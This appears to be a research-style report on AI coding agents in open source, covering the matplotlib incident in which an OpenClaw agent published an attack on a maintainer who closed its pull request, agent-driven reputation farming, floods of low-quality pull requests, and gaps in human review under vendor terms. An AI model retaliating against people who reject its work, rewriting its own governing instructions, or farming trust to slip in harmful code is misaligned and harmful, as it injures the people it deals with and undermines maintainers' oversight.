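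In a statement six days after the attack, the operator denied ordering it or reading it before publication. Read literally, one sentence of the statement is an admission that the operator told the agent what to say, but the surrounding sentences suggest that the operator left out a "not". After the agent reported the angry reaction to the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

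The operator also released SOUL.md, the file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down" for when the agent was right, as well as an instruction not to be an asshole. None of these lines is an instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw lets an agent edit the file, and the operator did not know when the "Don't stand down" line had appeared, so it is unclear whether a person or the agent wrote that line.

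Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent attacked him without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person posed as an agent. He found that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. This activity is the best evidence against a human impostor, because a person would not type for that long.

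The record is much weaker evidence about the operator's role, because the operator could have ordered the attack in one short message. Nobody outside has seen the messages between the operator and the agent, and the statement comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. But the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the operator were using it to stir up trouble. Shambaugh's ranking of the possibilities seems right, though the exact percentages are guesses.

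The agent's public posts, the closure and the apology are well established, but it is uncertain who the operator was, which model wrote the attack and where the more combative lines in SOUL.md came from.

### The rule and the reasons for it

The November 2025 version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* allowed people to use AI as an aid if they fully understood their changes and could explain why the changes were correct. It didn't mention agents that submit work on their own. Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, wrote on the pull request that the project expected the person running an agent to review its code. Rathbun's operator does not appear to have done so, and typically sent messages such as "what code did you fix?"

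Shambaugh had closed the request for the narrower reason that this issue was for human newcomers. At the time, the guide described good first issues only as suitable for new contributors, but the discussion under the issue made the restriction to humans clear.

Hoffmann's main concern was reviewers' time. "Agents change the cost balance between generating and reviewing code," he wrote, in a comment that the blog post *agentic smack down* quotes. The .NET team had run into the same problem with changes that its own members requested. Matplotlib also offers easy tasks to teach people who may contribute for years, so it gains very little if an agent does one. Shambaugh added that, for matplotlib specifically, people have to look at charts to judge whether they communicate well.

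The agent replied that maintainers should judge the code, not the coder. A rule about contributors will sometimes turn away good code, but maintainers can only find out whether code is good by reviewing it, and the rule exists to save them that work. In this case, the maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having. One of Shambaugh's readers objected that a human newcomer would then have wasted their time as well. That is a fair criticism of the issue, though a newcomer would at least have learned how the project works.

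Matplotlib's rule soon became stricter. On 23 February, developers of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, began voting on whether to adopt a copy of the rule that strictly forbade posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. It is unclear whether matplotlib added that ban before or after the attack. Jehudi (2026) replied that the proposal went too far, because a person might write the code and use AI to explain it to reviewers, especially if English was not their first language.

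By June, Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* permitted AI for translation and proofreading but barred outside agents from opening issues, submitting pull requests or commenting. In it, the maintainers also asked contributors to disclose their use of AI and said they would close AI-generated pull requests on good first issues. NumPy, the library that provides column_stack, has a similar rule in its *AI Policy* that a human must check generated code and submit the pull request.

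These rules give maintainers a reason to close a request without reading the code. They could not have prevented the attack, which began when Shambaugh enforced one of them.

### Who could have prevented it

The operator had the most control. They gave the agent a GitHub account and a blog, and could have required it to ask before publishing anything about a named person. They may not have foreseen this attack, but they told the agent not to consult them and knew it was arguing with strangers in public. After the attack they knew what had happened, so their conduct over the next six days is much harder to excuse.

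Shambaugh reproduces an argument against blaming the operator that was posted from the agent's account. According to this argument, a boss can discipline or dismiss an employee, while an operator can only add a note to an agent's instructions, and here the corrective note came after the damage. But operators can also withdraw an agent's passwords or switch it off, and the account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. The late correction also counts against the operator, who could have given the same instruction on the first day.

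OpenClaw's developers could not have known what this agent was doing on somebody else's machine, but they did choose the default settings. The standard SOUL.md contained the line "You're becoming someone" and invited the agent to rewrite the file. A default that required approval before any public post would probably have stopped the attack, unless the operator had turned it off. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral meet the maintainers building and securing it*, the maintainers say that users complained about tighter restrictions, while looser ones could lead to security incidents. Those complaints explain the choice, but a loose default also harms people who never installed the software, including maintainers like Shambaugh.

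The company behind the language model is harder to assess because nobody has identified the model. The operator switched between several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. But whichever model wrote the attack had the target's name and the hostile purpose in its context, and could have refused on that basis alone. Shambaugh believes ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. If the operator used a model that anyone can download, its developer could have trained it to refuse but could not have monitored its use or withdrawn it.

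GitHub hosted both the pull request and the agent's blog. It could hardly have checked the post before publication without reading everything its users write. Once someone complained, it could have removed the post or suspended the account, so it is better placed to limit harm than to prevent it. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record.

So the operator should answer first, and the others should answer for the narrower choices they made. But nobody could find the operator. On the agent's website, Rathbun introduces itself in *About MJ Rathbun* as a scientific programmer and names no one else.

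### Tying agents to people

Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their owners, make operators liable for them, and oblige platforms to enforce these requirements. He compares his case with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, which used quotations made up by an AI in its coverage of the story. Readers knew whom to blame, the site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. In Bovens's terms, there was an actor whom a forum could question. With Rathbun, as with the invented engineer behind Repairnator's patches, the forum could question only the persona, not the people behind it.

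A link to a person would also make the argument about autonomy matter less. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An "agent" label is therefore poor evidence of who wrote something. If the operator is answerable for the account either way, a victim doesn't have to prove whether a person or a model chose the words.

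Privacy is a serious objection. Thousands of angry strangers learned of this case within days, so publishing the operator's name would have exposed the operator to punishment that no one could control. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. A platform could reduce this risk by keeping the name confidential, passing complaints to the operator, and disclosing the name only under set conditions, such as a court order. However, hackers might steal the platform's list of names.

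Registering agents could also harm people who contribute under pseudonyms, because the platform has to work out which accounts are agents. Suppose 10,000 of a million accounts belong to agents, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 agents and 19,800 people. About two-thirds of those who must then identify themselves would be people, some of whom may have good reasons to hide their names from an employer or a government.

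Evasion would also be easy, because an operator can run an agent from an ordinary personal account or register it under somebody else's name. Registration would therefore do little against a determined attacker. It would work better on careless operators, and Rathbun's operator, if the statement is true, was careless rather than malicious. With a register, Shambaugh could have sent a complaint through GitHub on the first day instead of publicly asking the owner to come forward. For that reason, a confidential register of accounts openly run by agents seems worth trying. Extending it to every account that looks automated would burden pseudonymous contributors too much.

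### Agents that build a reputation

Maintainers often rely on a contributor's track record when they don't know who the contributor is, but another agent showed how weak a substitute that can be. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports a warning from Socket, a software security company. One of its developers, Nolan Lawson, who also maintains the PouchDB database, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender introduced itself as an autonomous agent, claimed at least six merged pull requests on OpenClaw and offered to work on important projects.

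Socket calls this reputation farming and argues that agents sending huge numbers of pull requests could prepare the way for supply chain attacks, in which someone slips harmful code into widely used software. This agent's offer of help was not an attack, and it was open about being an agent, but a less honest operator could use the same method to prepare one. Longterm Wiki puts matplotlib's downloads at about 130 million a month, so an account that gained the maintainers' trust would be very valuable to a criminal.

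A long record of contributions used to take a lot of work to fake. Someone who fixes one small fault a week needs nearly five months to collect 20 merges, and few people would do that in 50 projects at once just to abuse one of them later. An operator with enough agents could try it in all 50 and wait to see which maintainers become less careful. Many projects now limit what new contributors can do, but these limits only delay an agent that can build the record needed to lift them.

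Twenty good merges are also weaker evidence than they seem, even from an honest contributor. An agent that got 14% of its changes wrong would still have about a 5% chance of producing 20 sound ones in a row. This calculation does not apply to a deliberate attacker, who chooses when to send the first bad change.

Rathbun's operator switched models while keeping the same account name, and the agent could rewrite the file that governed its behaviour. A maintainer who came to trust such an account after one code change might be dealing with quite a different system by the next, a problem that human contributors don't present in the same way. Only the operator stayed the same, so a track record would be more useful if maintainers could attach it to that person.

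## Apache DataFusion and the limits on incoming pull requests

Agents can overwhelm maintainers even when nobody behaves badly. Apache DataFusion is an open source query engine, software that answers questions about stored data, such as how much each shop sold last month. Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, thinks most people who submit agents' work to the project mean well. They may only have told an agent to find and fix bugs in open source projects. But by late 2026, the project was receiving far more of this work than its maintainers could review.

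*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 requests in under three hours, and several accounts sent requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days.

Lamb believes that most of the new pull requests came from short prompts, with little or no human review. He can't know this for every request, but an account that opens one every 15 minutes leaves little time for anyone to read them.

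### When writing costs less than checking

Lamb used to give newcomers' pull requests priority because the project needed people to write code, and teaching them was an investment in its community (Lamb, 2026, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*). Opening a pull request also took enough work to show that the author cared about the project, which is no longer true now that a prompt can produce one.

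Lamb also often took weeks to reply to long-standing contributors, though he blames some of the delay on his habit of starting too many things at once. When he commented on a newcomer's code, he often got what looked like an unedited AI reply within minutes. He saw little value in such exchanges, since he could have prompted an AI himself.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose 20 volunteers each spend two hours a week writing one pull request for a project. A review takes 45 minutes, and the maintainers have 15 hours a week for reviewing, so they can handle exactly 20 requests. One volunteer then starts using an agent, needs only ten minutes per request and opens 12 in the same two hours. The project now receives 31 requests a week:

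weekly growth of the queue = requests opened − requests reviewed = 31 − 20 = 11

After 12 weeks, 132 requests are waiting for review, although only one of the 20 volunteers has changed anything. That volunteer spends two hours a week producing requests that take nine hours to review. To keep up, the maintainers would have to cut each review from 45 minutes to 29, which would pressure them to read less carefully.

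Companies seem to have a similar problem. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work. From each organisation's period of lowest AI use to its period of highest use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Other things will have changed between those periods too, so AI may not account for all of either increase.

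### What DataFusion changed

DataFusion's maintainers first limited how many pull requests each person could have open. Anyone without write access, the permission to change the project's code directly, can now have up to three open at a time, not counting drafts. Lamb says the limit makes contributors choose which changes matter most and explain why, which helps reviewers decide where to spend their time.

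The limit did not shrink the queue. It was in place by 19 October, and the number of open requests was still climbing on 1 December. The queue might have grown faster without it, but a limit per person can do little about a growing number of people:

largest possible queue = limit per person × number of contributors

In the invented example, a limit of three would keep the queue at 60 requests or fewer. But if 150 newcomers each opened two requests, they would add 300 without anyone reaching the limit. DataFusion, where the number of first-time authors had more than tripled, was closer to the second case.

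The maintainers also used the project's AI policy to tell agents to open requests only with meaningful human oversight, and they began closing unsupervised requests more quickly. A script now labels "prolific authors" who probably put little effort into each request. If such an author ignores review comments or answers with unedited agent output, the maintainers close the request. Lamb had always been reluctant to close people's requests, but he came to think these contributors were taking attention from everyone else. He doesn't report how many requests the maintainers closed this way.

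Moving the tests had the clearest effect. On some days in the autumn, continuous integration jobs waited more than seven hours to start, because the project ran them for every contributor on computing capacity shared with other Apache projects. The main tests now run in each contributor's own copy of the repository, using that person's GitHub allowance, and the project's own runs take minutes again. According to Apache DataFusion's contributor guide, the full set of tests still runs on the combined code before a merge, so the change adds little risk. However, it saves computing time rather than reviewers' time, which the project lacks most.

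The guide also describes an inactivity rule that is fairer than the usual stale bot's first warning. After 14 days without activity, a pull request becomes a draft only if it conflicts with newer code, fails its tests or has unanswered requests for changes, so one that is only waiting for a reviewer is unaffected. A longer timer still closes any pull request after 67 days without activity.

Lamb became stricter after he noticed maintainers approving code, apparently relying only on a coding agent's assessment. He sometimes asked for changes to pull requests that others had already approved. In one case, he asked the author to read the agent's long comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191, and the shorter version made the new behaviour easy to see. He also describes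 a series of patches from different authors, each adding a special case for one kind of query and introducing new errors. The team stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution.

These results are good, but each took a maintainer several rounds of review. Careful review improves what a project merges but worsens the shortage of reviewers in the short term.

### GitHub's limits

DataFusion's limit is a GitHub setting. In February 2026, GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* announced that maintainers could restrict pull requests to collaborators, who have write access, or turn them off. In June, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced a less drastic option, which lets maintainers cap how many pull requests each outsider may have open in a repository. Anyone who reaches the cap has to close a request, or wait for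 one to be merged, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt trusted contributors.

An agent's pull requests count towards the limit of the person using it, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. This ties agents slightly more closely to their operators, but GitHub can apply the rule only when it knows whose agent it is.

Projects have set different limits. Rouault (2026), in *Limit open pull requests from users without write access*, told the developers of MapServer, which publishes maps online, that he had set a limit of three because he was unwilling to review agents' requests. GRASS, a program for analysing geographic data, allows 20. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, explains that he wanted a limit that would stop one person from flooding the project but would not bother regular contributors.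 He exempted nobody, so the limit would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account.

Since August, GitHub has let an organization set one pull request limit for all its repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). But the limit applies separately in each repository, so an agent can have three open requests in each of 200 projects, 600 in total, without breaking any rule. GitHub says it is looking for ways to catch people who do this.

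Evidence that the limits work is mostly anecdotal. GitHub quotes a maintainer of AutoGPT, an agent project, who says the limit made the team want to review pull requests again. It also quotes a Homebrew maintainer who says the limit keeps the volume manageable. GitHub chose these quotations to promote its own feature, and it gives no figures on waiting times or the quality of pull requests before and after the limits were introduced.

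### What maintainers flagged as slop

Maintainers often call low-quality AI work "slop", particularly when people produce it quickly and in bulk. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied how common it was and why maintainers rejected it. They searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained terms such as "slop" or "ai spam". After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 requests from July 2024 to July 2026.

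The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, and stayed near that level for the next two months. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any such requests, and half of those had fewer than five. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454, and click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Together, these two accounted for about 42% of the total.

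These numbers are a minimum, because most maintainers who close a bad pull request probably never label it. Some of the increase may come from the word "slop" becoming more popular. The study ended before DataFusion's autumn surge, so it can't show whether the May peak was temporary.

The 1,786 requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had opened only one, so a limit on requests per person would have stopped few of these authors. The requests also looked ordinary in size, with a median of one commit and two changed files. Raskin and colleagues found the same medians in a study of 166,884 requests from before AI coding tools, so a filter for very large requests would miss most slop.

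Maintainers merged 11 of the requests, or 0.6%, counting open ones as unmerged. The low rate is unsurprising because they had already labelled the requests as slop. They closed half of the rejected requests within about six hours. Only 13.9% of authors disclosed at the start that they had used AI, and another 1.6% admitted it after a maintainer asked.

The researchers also read the discussions to see what reasons maintainers gave. A request could have more than one:

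| Maintainers' reason | All projects | Without transformers and click |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Added nothing of value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| The author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another request | 76 | 48 |

The study's abstract says that most requests got no explanation, but the 439 that got none are only about a quarter of the total, and most of those came from the two busiest projects. Maintainers may have stayed silent out of fatigue, as Raskin and colleagues suggest, or because of a policy of not arguing with people who send slop. Either way, when a maintainer closes a request without explanation, its author doesn't know what to do differently. That is unjust to someone who wrote the code unaided,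 and such a person can't easily disprove a reason like "looked AI-generated". Only 4.1% of authors protested, which may mean that the labels were usually right or that few authors cared enough to reply.

### Why curl could not refuse its reports

Maintainers can close a pull request unread and lose, at worst, a useful change. They have less choice about security reports. From April 2019, curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ran a bug bounty that paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the bounty paid out more than $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But the share of reports that maintainers confirmed fell from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in reports that AI had made up.

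Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, first tried milder measures. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also banned some of them, though they could open new accounts, and tried public shaming, which worked only partly. curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 to remove the financial incentive to invent reports.

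The invented reports then largely disappeared, but the workload grew. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that curl was confirming 15–16% of them. This means curl was confirming vulnerabilities at least six times as fast as in 2025. Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money. But maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

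Some people advised Stenberg to ignore anything an AI had helped to write. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he replied that a real vulnerability puts users at risk no matter who or what found it. By October, curl was getting about ten reports a day. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that people should post low- or medium-severity reports publicly so that anyone could help assess them. Attackers can read those reports too, but curl still keeps reports of serious vulnerabilities private.

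curl's pull requests became harder to manage later. In January, Stenberg had not considered them a problem, because nobody needed to look at one until it had passed about 200 automatic jobs. In October, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, reported a steep rise in AI-assisted requests of mixed quality, and curl cut its limit to two per person. Automatic tests probably filter agents' work less well than people's, since an agent can keep revising its code until they pass.

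### Projects that closed the door

Some projects no longer let strangers submit code. Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. Treude and Baltes quote its maintainers' explanation that agents had "eliminated the natural effort-based backpressure" against careless contributions. Vouching restores some of that effort, since newcomers have to persuade a maintainer before sending code.

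tldraw, a drawing tool, began closing all outside requests automatically in January 2026. As Telerik's blog recounts, its creator Steve Ruiz had seen many AI-written requests that were formally correct but misunderstood the code, from authors who rarely followed up. Ruiz regarded an open request as a commitment by the maintainers to review it carefully, and they could no longer keep that commitment.

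Flue, a toolkit for building agents, also closes outside pull requests, but it turns each one into an issue or a discussion. In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) explains that Flue's creator, Fred Schott, wants to keep the information in a request without having to review its code. This makes sense if the maintainers' own agents can write a fix in minutes, because the useful part of an outsider's contribution is then the report of a problem.

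Vercel, a web hosting company, has gone furthest in using its own agents. In late June, its AI SDK, a set of tools for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes, while a person decided whether to merge. Four weeks later, it reported that these agents wrote 25–35% of the pull requests it merged and closed 70–80% of issues. These figures are early and self-reported, and they don't measure how many of the closed issues were solved.

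Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, says the team can come to trust an agent whose instructions it wrote and whose record on one kind of fault it knows. The team can judge how far to trust such an agent more accurately than it could with strangers' agents, which may run on a different model each week. Accountability is also simpler because the maintainers operate the agent themselves.

### What happens to newcomers

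Judging the sender instead of the code also turns away people who have done nothing wrong. Lamb now prioritizes pull requests from DataFusion users, previous contributors and accounts more than a year old, as well as requests that other contributors have approved. He admits that this creates a "chicken-and-egg problem" for newcomers, who need a track record to get reviews but can't build one without them. He is confident that motivated people will find a way, but it will be hard to tell whether he is right because those who give up leave no trace.

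GitHub's newer settings have the same problem. Chiang describes rules GitHub added on 28 October that can exempt a contributor from a project's limit if their account is old enough or the project has merged enough of their pull requests. A beginner with a new account meets neither condition.

Treude and Baltes point out that maintainers have traditionally used newcomers' visible activity to decide whom to trust with write access. If restrictions reduce that activity, projects may have fewer reviewers in a few years, worsening the shortage the restrictions were meant to relieve. Matplotlib's rule reserving easy tasks for human newcomers at least protects one way for them to start contributing.

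*When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython conference. The organisers expected complaints about reviewing time, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human contact. Many had enjoyed teaching new contributors, and now they often couldn't tell whether they were talking to a person. One maintainer told a contributor that their text looked AI-written, then learned that the contributor had written it themselves the night before. A discussion among fifteen people can't show how common this is, but a beginner wrongly suspected of using AI might not come back.

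### Why limits do little for security

Chiang objects to treating restrictions on outsiders as a security measure. The malicious releases of xz, a compression tool, and those spread by the Shai-Hulud worm came from developer accounts that people already trusted. Limits on pull requests would not have stopped them, because an attacker needs only one pull request and people with write access are exempt from the limit.

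The limits still serve a purpose, because most maintainers adopted them to save time. But maintainers have reason to stay careful once the limits are in place. Those who see fewer strangers may feel safer and check regular contributors less.

Chiang thinks projects should instead manage permissions better and give outsiders a larger share of the reviewing. DataFusion's guide already encourages people waiting for a review to review someone else's pull request. That could help considerably if they read the code themselves, but it will help little if they paste it into an agent and pass on the answer.

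### When AI contributions became useful

Not every maintainer wants fewer AI-written pull requests. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for adding a terminal to an app, and estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of its pull requests. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) recalls that the first AI-written fixes he saw, in other people's copies of the code, hid symptoms and were not worth merging. Over the past year, the AI-written fixes he sees have mostly become roughly right.

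Users who would once have reported a fault and waited now send a possible fix with the report. De Icaza treats each pull request as evidence that a real person ran into a real problem, even if the code needs more work. Before reading a patch closely, he has two AI systems review it, and they often find design flaws that would have taken him hours to trace. He then tells the contributor what to change or, if they have stopped responding, finishes the work himself.

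This seems to contradict Lamb, who still sees plenty of code that works but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. The main difference may be who sends the pull requests. SwiftTerm's contributors apparently use it, and Lamb also prioritizes users, because they know which changes would help and can judge what their agents produce. The flood of requests to DataFusion came largely from accounts with no obvious need for the software. De Icaza also pays for the AI reviews, and after seven years of maintaining SwiftTerm he can tell when one is wrong. He accepts that this kind of reviewing is much harder for a large project with a few overstretched maintainers.

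He objects to rules that depend on how someone wrote the code. He submitted a small fix to Godot, a game engine, after his team had tested it in use, and disclosed that AI had helped. The project rejected it under its AI rules. His team has another 60 to 80 improvements that it may now keep to itself. He argues that such rules punish honest people and reward those who hide their tools. Few of the authors in Raskin and colleagues' study disclosed their use of AI, which fits his argument, though many may not have thought to mention it.

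He would instead accept any contributor who understands the problem, has tested the fix and can discuss it. This is a better standard than a ban, but applying it takes up the reviewing time that a ban saves.

### What might replace pull requests

Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents to see whether people were proposing something better than pull requests. The documents came from 31 organisations and individuals and were published between October 2025 and October 2026. Companies that sell development tools or services wrote 22 of them, and maintainers wrote nine.

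The most common complaint was a shortage of reviewers, which appeared in 35 documents and was the only complaint that every type of author raised. Otherwise, maintainers and vendors worried about different things. All nine documents by maintainers discussed what projects should expect of contributors, and seven discussed who is responsible for a change, but none mentioned the strain on GitHub's infrastructure. Vendors were the main group to complain that projects lose the prompts and decisions behind agents' code. Two of the companies that raised this, Zed and Entire, sell products that store those records, so they had a commercial reason to emphasise it.

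The sample isn't representative, because the search began with news coverage of a Zed product. Two AI models did much of the classification, though one of the researchers settled their disagreements. The contrast between maintainers and vendors is still large enough to take seriously.

Twelve documents proposed restricting pull requests and eleven proposed replacing them. Seven of the twelve were policies that projects had already adopted, while only Zed reported using a replacement. In its tool, Delta, developers write, review and merge changes inside conversations with agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta's own code this way. The conversations record why each change was made, but nobody had tested whether such records help reviewers find faults.

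Delta doesn't yet give strangers a way to contribute. Zed still accepts pull requests for its code editor because, its founder said, "we're not going to strand contributors to prove a point". Two other authors suggested "prompt requests", in which an outsider submits instructions for an agent instead of code. In one version, the maintainers refine the instructions and run the agent themselves. They would be the agent's operators and would know exactly what they had asked for, but they would still have to check its code. Neither author reported a project that had tried it.

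## Who must check an agent's code under vendor terms and project rules

Limits on pull requests reduce how much agent code a project has to check, but someone still has to check the rest. Two kinds of documents cover who must do this: the terms that customers accept when they use a coding agent, and the rules of the projects that receive its code.

### One faulty change from assignment to deployment

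Suppose Ruth works for an online shop and asks GitHub's Copilot agent to speed up refunds. The agent's code works, except that a shopper who clicks the refund button twice gets the money twice. Ruth's colleague Tom approves the pull request, Ruth merges it, and the shop deploys the new code, putting it into use.

Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, divided this process into nine steps. They collected 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, covering four coding tools (Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and the terms of seven providers as they stood in August 2026. For each step, they looked for who may act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains. Their findings for Copilot apply to Ruth's case as follows:

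| Step | Who may act | Whether anyone must check | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the task | Ruth, who has write access | Does not apply | The assigned issue |
| Planning | The agent | No, though Ruth can read the plan | The plan, in the agent's session |
| Writing the code | The agent | Does not apply | A signed commit with the agent as author and Ruth as co-author |
| Opening the pull request | The agent | Does not apply | The pull request |
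| Running the tests | Someone with write access | That person must click to start them, unless the shop has turned this off | The test run |
| Review | Tom | No, though GitHub advises it | A comment, if Tom submits one |
| Approval | Tom, but not Ruth or the agent | Only if the shop requires approvals | The submitted review |
| Merge | Ruth or Tom | A person must merge the agent's pull request | The merge |
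| Deployment | People the shop has named | Only if the shop has set this up | The deployment approval |

The agent can't get its code into use alone, but no step in the process requires anyone to read it. The tests run the same way whether or not the person who starts them has looked at the code. If the shop hasn't turned on required approvals, Ruth can merge the change without Tom's approval. GitHub's Copilot app lets a user tell an agent session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the project's rules allow.

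### What customers agree to

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools as they stood in February 2026. The providers generally gave customers the rights to the generated code and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful.

Some terms also limited what a customer could recover or required the customer to cover the provider's losses. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains required customers to compensate them for certain legal claims. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid, whichever was greater. A programmer who had paid $60 could recover at most $100, however much a faulty refund system gave away. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over its tools' output, but not if they had ignored or switched off relevant safety features.

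Treude's main criticism is that these terms treat delegating work to an agent as ordinary tool use. Under them, Ruth has the same responsibility whether she accepts one suggested line or leaves an agent to work alone for an hour. This made sense when programmers saw each suggestion as it appeared, but it's less clear that it makes sense when an agent changes twenty files. Treude proposes dividing responsibility among the people who start a task, approve its plan, carry it out and merge the result.

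Five of the nine steps, including review and merging, don't appear in any of the 18 policy documents that Farrag and Saber collected. Words for the other four appear only in unrelated senses, such as assigning a contract to another company.

Ruth's duty to check the code may also depend on how the shop bought Copilot. GitHub's terms for individual users explicitly require them to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such requirement in the three documents GitHub publishes for volume-licence customers, who probably run the most agents. However, GitHub also refers these customers to Microsoft's terms, which the study did not cover. The difference may also matter less than it seems, because general law can impose duties that a contract doesn't mention.

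### When software approves the change

Cursor's terms make customers responsible for evaluating the code it suggests, but Cursor also offers a feature that does some of the evaluating. The feature estimates the risk of each pull request and can approve those below a limit the customer sets, unless an AI reviewer has found a problem that needs a person's attention. If Ruth's shop had used this feature and it had rated the refund change as low risk, Tom might never have seen the change.

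This doesn't contradict Cursor's terms, since people can remain responsible for a job they delegate. Farrag and Saber accept that, but they worry that the documented record doesn't distinguish the software's approval from a person's. The feature can even run under the account of the employee who set it up.

People often describe human oversight on a single scale, from full human control to none. Farrag and Saber instead ask whether work has to stop until a check takes place, and whether a person does the checking. The answers can combine in four ways:

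| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Work must wait for the check | A colleague's required approval | Cursor's risk-based approval, or required tests |
| Work can go ahead without it | Advice to read a change before merging | An AI reviewer's comments |

A company can therefore truthfully report that every change needs approval even if no person reads some of them.

A compulsory check may also be easy to avoid. Farrag and Saber found 15 mechanisms that made work wait for a check, but customers could turn 13 of them on or off, or let some people bypass them. The vendors stated the default setting for only six. Farrag and Saber inferred that the other nine were off until someone enabled them.

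Projects that auto-merge Dependabot's updates use rules based on simple facts, such as whether the tests passed and whether the update is a minor one. Cursor's feature assesses the particular change, so its decisions are harder to predict. It could catch a dangerous change that a simple rule would miss, but it could also misclassify the refund fault as a harmless improvement.

Cursor is no longer the only vendor to offer this. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code reviewer approve pull requests, with the option off by default.

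### What an approval records

None of the documents in the collection describes a record showing that a customer carried out the check the terms require. If an auditor asked about the double refunds seven months after the merge, GitHub's audit log would no longer hold the merge events, because it keeps events for only 180 days. The log's documentation also lists no field that separates an approving review from a comment. Farrag and Saber conclude that the published record could not show who endorsed the change or why.

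That conclusion should be limited to the audit log. The pull request's page shows approvals separately from comments and doesn't delete them after 180 days, so the auditor could still find Tom's name there. But the page would look the same whether Tom had tested the refund button or only glanced at the test results. A missing review also wouldn't prove that nobody had read the code, and the same is true of merges in public repositories that have no recorded review.

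Claims that no document mentions something are easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber made eight such claims, and readers who hadn't made them refuted five. At first, they found nothing to stop Claude Code from merging unapproved code. Saber then read the full set of pages and found an automatic mode in which a second model blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, until a person allows it. They had also overlooked a page describing a required approval before Devin deploys code through its hosting feature.

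The claim that nothing records the customer's check did not go through the same formal retest, although Saber's reading covered the vendors' pages. Farrag and Saber suggest keeping in mind that only three of their eight earlier claims survived. The claim is probably right about the documents they collected, but those documents can quickly go out of date, as GitHub's new approval option shows.

A short note on what the reviewer tried would be a more useful record of checking than a compulsory box, and harder to fake. Some people doubt that such records would be useful, because reading code leaves no natural trace and reviewers would tick a box whether or not they had read anything. If Tom had to describe one way the refunds could go wrong and how he had tested for it, he might have thought of clicking twice. If he wrote only "looks fine", the auditor could at least see how little he had checked.

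### Gaps, crumple zones and vacuums

Researchers have three terms for cases where nobody, or the wrong person, ends up responsible for what a machine did.

The oldest is the responsibility gap, from Matthias (2004). As Farrag and Saber summarise it, a gap arises when an operator can't fully predict a machine's behaviour, so the usual conditions for holding the operator responsible aren't met, and the machine can't bear responsibility either. Ruth could not have predicted this fault, but she knew that agents make mistakes and could have tested the change before merging it, so there is little reason to think nobody is responsible. The case would be closer to a gap if Cursor's feature had approved and merged the change without anyone seeing it. Even then, whoever turned the feature on could answer for letting some changes through unread.

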